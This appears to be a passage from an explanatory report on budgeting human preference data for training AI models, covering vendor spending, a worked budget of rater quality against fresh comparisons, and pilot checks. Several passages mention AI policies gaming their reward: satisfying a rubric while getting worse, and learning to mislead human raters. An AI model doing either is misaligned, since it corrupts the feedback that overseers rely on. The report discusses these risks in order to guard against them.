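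A rubric changes the choice between better evaluation and fresh comparisons because an AI judge can apply it to every new output the policy produces for the request it was written for. A comparison covers only two outputs and becomes less useful as the policy changes. At $45 an hour, the rate in the advertisement the writer answered, a rubric that takes four hours would cost $180 in wages, about as much as 77 comparisons at $2.33 each. That could be worth paying if the policy will train on the request many times. But the policy can learn to satisfy the rubric while getting worse in ways it doesn't cover, so people still have to read the outputs. People also still rate outputs directly, and the same writer's next project was to rate chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

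Demand at data vendors has also moved from labels towards complete tasks, simulated software environments and programs that verify the result, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Automatic checks need human work too. The report notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and that 59.4% of the 138 tasks examined had substantial defects.

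Huxiu also reports that some laboratories now train a model with and without a supplier's data, measure the difference, and blacklist suppliers whose data does not help. This comparison is close to a direct measurement of the data's marginal return. Laboratories need it partly because some vendors cheat. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan, or roughly 20 to 45 cents. The first 5% of the items were carefully labelled and the other 95% were padding. A buyer who checked only the first delivery would have approved the whole order, so checks should cover random items from every batch.

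### What laboratories spend

The best public evidence of spending is the vendors' revenue. Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that build foundation models. The Information obtained a financial document with these figures, and 茄子 (2026) relayed them in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*.

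Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, which implies contractor pay of about $3.7 million a day, close to the more than $4 million a day reported later in the year. At that share, a laboratory pays about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a contractor, so an engineer who earns $120 an hour would cost the laboratory about $180. This mark-up is larger than the one-third platform fee assumed earlier for crowdworkers.

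Other figures are rougher. Surge AI, a competitor, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Forbes reporting cited by Huxiu (虎嗅网). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, also citing Forbes, puts the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year. Huxiu gives a lower estimate for core Chinese budgets for high-end data, one to two billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million). The two spending estimates probably cover different things, and neither is precise enough to show which kind of data is growing.

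None of these totals measures how much laboratories spend on comparisons. Vendors also sell example answers, rubrics, model testing and simulated environments, and EconoTimes notes that there is no separate estimate for environments. Vendor revenue leaves out the time of a laboratory's own staff, which was a significant cost even in the 2020 summarisation project. Meta published the number of comparisons behind Llama 2-Chat but not what it paid for them. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives neither the number of user ratings nor their weight in training. The most useful figures would be results from laboratories' own tests with and without each supplier's data, broken down by type of label and price. Laboratories have a commercial reason to keep those private, since competitors could use them to decide which data to buy.

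## A worked budget and how to find the weaker side

A lab can estimate which purchase is better even without another company's test results. It needs to know the price of a label, how reliable its raters are, the cost of starting a collection round, and roughly how useful old comparisons still are.

### Four ways to spend $60,000

Suppose the budget is $60,000. Every figure below is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow:

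- General raters cost $1 per comparison and are right 70% of the time. That price is above the $0.10 to $0.70 that Liu and colleagues estimate and below the $2.33 calculated earlier for a long answer.
- Careful raters cost $3 per comparison and are right 85% of the time.
- Collecting fresh comparisons takes four rounds, and each costs $2,500 to set up. A single batch of old outputs has no set-up cost.
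- Raters make independent errors and are as reliable on new outputs as on old ones.
- A noise-free comparison of old outputs is worth $w$ times as much as one of the current policy's outputs. This is the *relevance weight*. If $w$ is 0.5, two old comparisons do the work of one fresh one.

The effective number of comparisons is the number of labels times $(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the error rate. For old outputs, the formula has an additional factor of $w$.

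| Option | Labels | Effective comparisons | If $w$ = 0.8 | If $w$ = 0.5 | If $w$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general raters, old outputs | 60,000 | 9,600 × $w$ | 7,680 | 4,800 | 960 |
| B: general raters, fresh outputs | 50,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| C: careful raters, old outputs | 20,000 | 9,800 × $w$ | 7,840 | 4,900 | 980 |
| D: careful raters, fresh outputs | 16,667 | 8,170 | 8,170 | 8,170 | 8,170 |

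Option B beats option A when $w$ is below 0.83. The choice of raters hardly matters here, because careful raters cost three times as much and each of their labels carries 3.06 times as much information.

Wrongly choosing old outputs can lose much more than wrongly choosing new ones. If old outputs are just as useful as new ones, buying comparisons of new outputs wastes a sixth of the budget on set-up. If $w$ is 0.1, which would match the tenfold label saving in simulation, buying comparisons of old outputs gives 88% fewer effective comparisons. But 0.1 is probably too low for four ordinary rounds, because that saving came partly from choosing informative pairs.

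### Where the choice changes

Under these assumptions, the laboratory can choose its raters and its outputs separately. The relevance weight affects A and C equally, and set-up costs affect B and D equally, so the choice of raters depends only on their price and reliability. The table gives the highest price at which careful raters are worth hiring if general raters cost $1.

| General raters' reliability | Careful raters 80% reliable | 85% | 90% |
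|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $9.00 | $12.25 | $16.00 |
| 65% | $4.00 | $5.44 | $7.11 |
| 70% | $2.25 | $3.06 | $4.00 |
| 75% | $1.44 | $1.96 | $2.56 |
| 80% | $1.00 | $1.36 | $1.78 |

A five-point error in the general raters' measured reliability can therefore reverse the decision. At $3, raters who are 85% reliable are good value if the general raters are right 65% of the time, but poor value if the general raters are right 75% of the time.

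For the choice of outputs, fresh comparisons win when

$$w < 1 - \frac{\text{total set-up cost}}{\text{budget}}$$

If set-up costs $5,000 per round, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.67, and at $10,000 it falls to 0.33. With the original set-up cost and a budget of $600,000, it rises to 0.98. Large budgets therefore favour fresh comparisons, because set-up takes a smaller share of the money. Stopping after three rounds would leave 8,400 effective comparisons instead of 8,000, and Wolf and colleagues found little further gain after the third round in most of their simulations.

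The threshold of 0.83 somewhat favors option B, because B's first three batches are old by the last round. If each comparison in those batches were worth only $w$ by then, B would provide $2{,}000 + 6{,}000w$ effective comparisons and would beat A only when $w$ was below 0.56. The real threshold should lie between 0.56 and 0.83, since outputs from the previous round are usually closer to the current policy's than the original outputs are.

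The two choices interact if raters are less accurate on new outputs. Suppose general raters' accuracy falls from 70% to 65% and careful raters' accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. Option B then provides 4,500 effective comparisons and option D provides 6,000. The five-point drop removes 44% of the information in general raters' comparisons but only 27% in careful raters', so a laboratory that buys fresh comparisons of hard outputs has more reason to pay for careful raters.

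### What the relevance weight might be

No study has measured $w$ for human labels on a frontier model. The best evidence of how quickly old comparisons lose relevance comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports how well successive reward models predicted raters' choices in four batches of conversations collected between September and December 2024. The reward models were right 72% to 74% of the time on batches in their training data, but only 56% to 62% of the time on later batches. When raters chatted with the characters live, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%.

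Some of that gap must come from changes in users' prompts as well as in the policy's outputs. In a live test, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts raised their measure of active users' engagement by 10.6%. Both copies generated their own training outputs, so only the source of the prompts differed.

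In other settings $w$ can be above 1. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that a base model with only supervised training learned more from a much stronger model's outputs than from its own, while two models that had already had full instruction training did better with their own outputs. The weight may also vary by task. Li and Khashabi found that on-policy pairs helped with mathematics but not with creative writing, so a laboratory that trains on both may need a separate $w$ for each.

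Reweighting old comparisons may also raise $w$ without buying labels. When Ackermann and colleagues tested their reweighting method with GPT-4.1 Nano as both rater and final judge, the policy's win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Trying reweighting first gives a fairer idea of what fresh comparisons would add.

A single value of $w$ is only an approximation. Even unlimited old comparisons would leave some error, so the ten-thousandth old comparison is worth less, relative to a fresh one, than each of the first thousand was. A laboratory that already has many old comparisons should assume a lower $w$ for the next batch of them.

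### An error that cheap raters share

The formula can overstate the value of option A if the general raters' mistakes are not independent. In the earlier example, every rater prefers the worse output on one pair in five, but average reliability is still 70%, so the formula would still give option A 9,600 effective comparisons. But the 12,000 labels on the misleading pairs would all train the reward model to prefer the worse output, and doubling the budget would add another 12,000 wrong labels on such pairs.

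A small shared bias can outweigh all the random error in a large dataset. Suppose the laboratory wants to know how often the more confident of two answers is better. With 8,000 effective comparisons on this question, the standard error is 0.56 percentage points, so a shared bias of one point towards confident answers would do more harm than the random error. If the laboratory split those comparisons equally among 100 such questions, the standard error on each would be 5.6 points, and a one-point bias would hardly matter. Shared bias therefore matters more as the budget grows, because extra labels reduce only the random error.

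Training can also make a small bias worse, because it reinforces whatever behaviour the reward model overrates. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimising a flawed reward can make a policy jump to qualitatively different behaviour, and interprets the finding that policies learned to mislead human raters as an example of such a jump. If that is right, the harm need not be proportional to the bias.

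Data cleaning may not help either. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used source of human preferences did much worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and kept only data on the relevant subject. If the other raters share an error that the careful raters do not make, options C and D are better than the table suggests.

### Measuring the weaker side

Three measurements help locate the problem: the reward model's accuracy on new and old outputs, raters' agreement with careful specialists, and how true quality changes as the reward score rises.

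A drop in reward model accuracy between old and new outputs points to a shortage of fresh comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this drop the reward-model generalisation gap. To measure it, the laboratory has the same raters judge held-out pairs of both kinds. About 200 pairs of each kind are enough to detect a gap as large as Meta's. Detecting a drop from 70% to 60% takes about 470 of each, and detecting a drop from 70% to 65% takes about 1,800. These sizes give a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level.

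Rater errors make the gap look smaller. If the reward model is truly right with probability $a$, raters are right with probability $r$, and their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(r-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the reward model's true accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, its measured accuracy would fall from 62% to 58% with the general raters and from 71% to 64% with the careful ones. Measured accuracy would also fall if the raters became less reliable, so the laboratory needs a specialist check before it attributes the drop to the reward model.

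Nie and colleagues ran into this problem with real raters. On test pairs labelled by one rater, training raised their reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Agreed pairs are also easier, but most of the improvement had not shown up with single labels. For training, single labels worked as well as unanimous ones, so it makes sense to pay for repeated votes on the test set and single votes on the rest.

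To estimate $w$, the laboratory can train one reward model on 2,000 fresh comparisons and others on 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 old ones, then test them all on the same fresh pairs. If 4,000 old comparisons give the same accuracy as the 2,000 fresh ones, $w$ is about 0.5. If accuracy with old comparisons levels off below the fresh model's accuracy, adding more old ones cannot make up the difference. All the models should start from a checkpoint that has not seen any of these labels.

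Even a well-measured accuracy is an uncertain guide to how much training will improve the policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with 13 reward models each, and the correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4. They predicted the gain better when they ignored ranking errors in which the worse output still scored below the policy's average, since training rarely moves the policy towards such outputs. This adjustment takes a few extra samples and no new labels.

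Low agreement with specialists suggests that the evaluators are the weaker side. On 200 fresh pairs, a measured reliability of 70% has a standard error of 3.2 points, so within one standard error the value of a label could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.22 effective comparisons. The pilot can separate good raters from poor ones, but it cannot decide between close options such as A and C, where the choice makes little difference anyway.

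Having two general raters judge each of the same 200 pairs can reveal shared errors. If their errors are independent and the second rater is 70% reliable, the second will be wrong on 30% of the pairs the first gets wrong. In the example with misleading pairs, that rate would be 71%. Hard pairs also make errors coincide, but if raters do no worse than chance on the hardest pairs, the rate cannot exceed 50%. A rate clearly above 50% means that some pairs systematically mislead raters. With about 60 errors by the first rater, the difference between 50% and 71% is a little over three standard errors.

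The laboratory should spread these checks over many people, because two hundred judgements from only four people would mostly reflect those four people's habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits across items increased the number of raters needed for a reliable test. On a set of toxicity ratings, the best number rose from 9 to 20.

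The last measurement shows whether the reward is still leading the policy in the right direction. The laboratory saves versions of the policy at several reward levels and has careful raters compare a late version with an earlier one. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of decisive judgements needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

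Here $\delta$ is how far the win rate is from 50%. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 260 judgements, and detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,050. Lee recommends estimating $\delta$ with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In one example, a 56% win rate over 50 judgements implies a full test of about 731, but the pilot's standard error is seven points, so the real requirement could be far higher. Lee also proves that when differences are spread across many kinds of prompt, no allocation of judgements does substantially better than sampling prompts in their usual proportions.

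Meta's twelfth version of its character model shows why this test matters. The reward model trained on user conversations rated it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated it higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the engagement of active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat disagreement between the two reward models as a warning and try to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%. Engagement was the product's goal, but it is a poor measure of whether advice is true or useful.

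Training curves can't replace an outside check. *EvalStop* (2026), which proposes a way to stop over-optimised runs early, found that stopping runs when training loss plateaued caught only 38.3% of those that were over-optimised and also stopped 24.7% of healthy runs. With an outside measure of quality, the share of healthy runs stopped fell to 1.5%.

Taken together, the accuracy and agreement results suggest what to buy:

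| Reward model accuracy on new outputs | Raters' agreement with specialists on new outputs | Sensible purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower than on old outputs | High | Fresh comparisons from the same raters |
| Similar to old outputs | Low | Better raters, instructions or assistance |
| Much lower than on old outputs | Low | Better raters on fresh outputs |
| Similar to old outputs | High | Neither yet |

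If true quality falls in the last case, the laboratory should try a stronger KL penalty or stop training earlier, and have people read the highest-scoring outputs. A sample of ordinary pairs may contain too few of the high-scoring but poor outputs that the policy has learned to produce.

A full pilot might cost about $9,000, or 15% of the budget. Careful raters would judge 500 old and 500 fresh pairs for $3,000. One specialist, at $14 per judgement, and two general raters would check 200 of the fresh pairs for $3,200. The 2,000 fresh training comparisons, which remain useful after the pilot, would add $2,000, and comparing two versions of the policy would add about $800. A cheaper start would be the specialist check plus 200 old and 200 fresh pairs, which would be enough to reveal a large problem.

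### What studies of another budget split suggest

Researchers have studied a related choice in more detail: how to divide an annotation budget between demonstrations (example answers for the model to imitate) and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. Below 1,000 examples, buying only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, a higher share of comparisons usually did better, often three comparisons for every demonstration.

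Spending nothing on demonstrations hurt results, especially in mathematics, where the untrained model often answered without showing any steps. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved mathematics results by 15% to 20%. A good split could also save many labels. On three tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter spent on demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters spent on them.

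Wang and colleagues looked for all the splits that performed close to the best one. They tried five splits on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with up to 15,000 examples in most experiments. On most tasks, the splits that kept at least 90% of the best performance covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This near-best range generally widened when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons.

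These findings are compatible because additional labels bring diminishing returns. If four times as many labels would have improved performance by only a few per cent, a split that loses less than 10% of performance may still waste most of the labels.

A laboratory could similarly make a sizeable error in estimating whether better evaluators or fresh comparisons would help more, and still train nearly as good a policy. If Aouad and colleagues' formula for diminishing returns applied to effective comparisons, option A would achieve 97% of option B's gain at $w = 0.5$ and 87% at $w = 0.1$.

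The formula leaves out drift and shared errors. Neither study of demonstrations varied rater reliability or bought new human comparisons as the policy changed, and Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of task. A wide range of budget splits is most likely to work well when better evaluators and more samples both reduce random error. If all the cheap raters reward the same false answer, the money may have to go to a better evaluator first.

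Wang and colleagues also propose using a small model to choose the split. The developer tries five splits at the full annotation budget, keeps those within 5% or 10% of the best, and uses the middle of the range they cover for the large model. In their tests, the chosen split met the same tolerance on the larger model 94.3% of the time at 5% and 97.1% at 10%.

This shortcut is riskier for choosing evaluators. A small model's mistakes may be easy to spot, so general raters could look reliable in the trial and then misjudge the large model's more persuasive answers. The small model's outputs may also drift in a different direction from the large model's. The shortcut can still help test the training code and the collection process, but the laboratory should measure reliability and relevance on outputs from the policy it intends to train.
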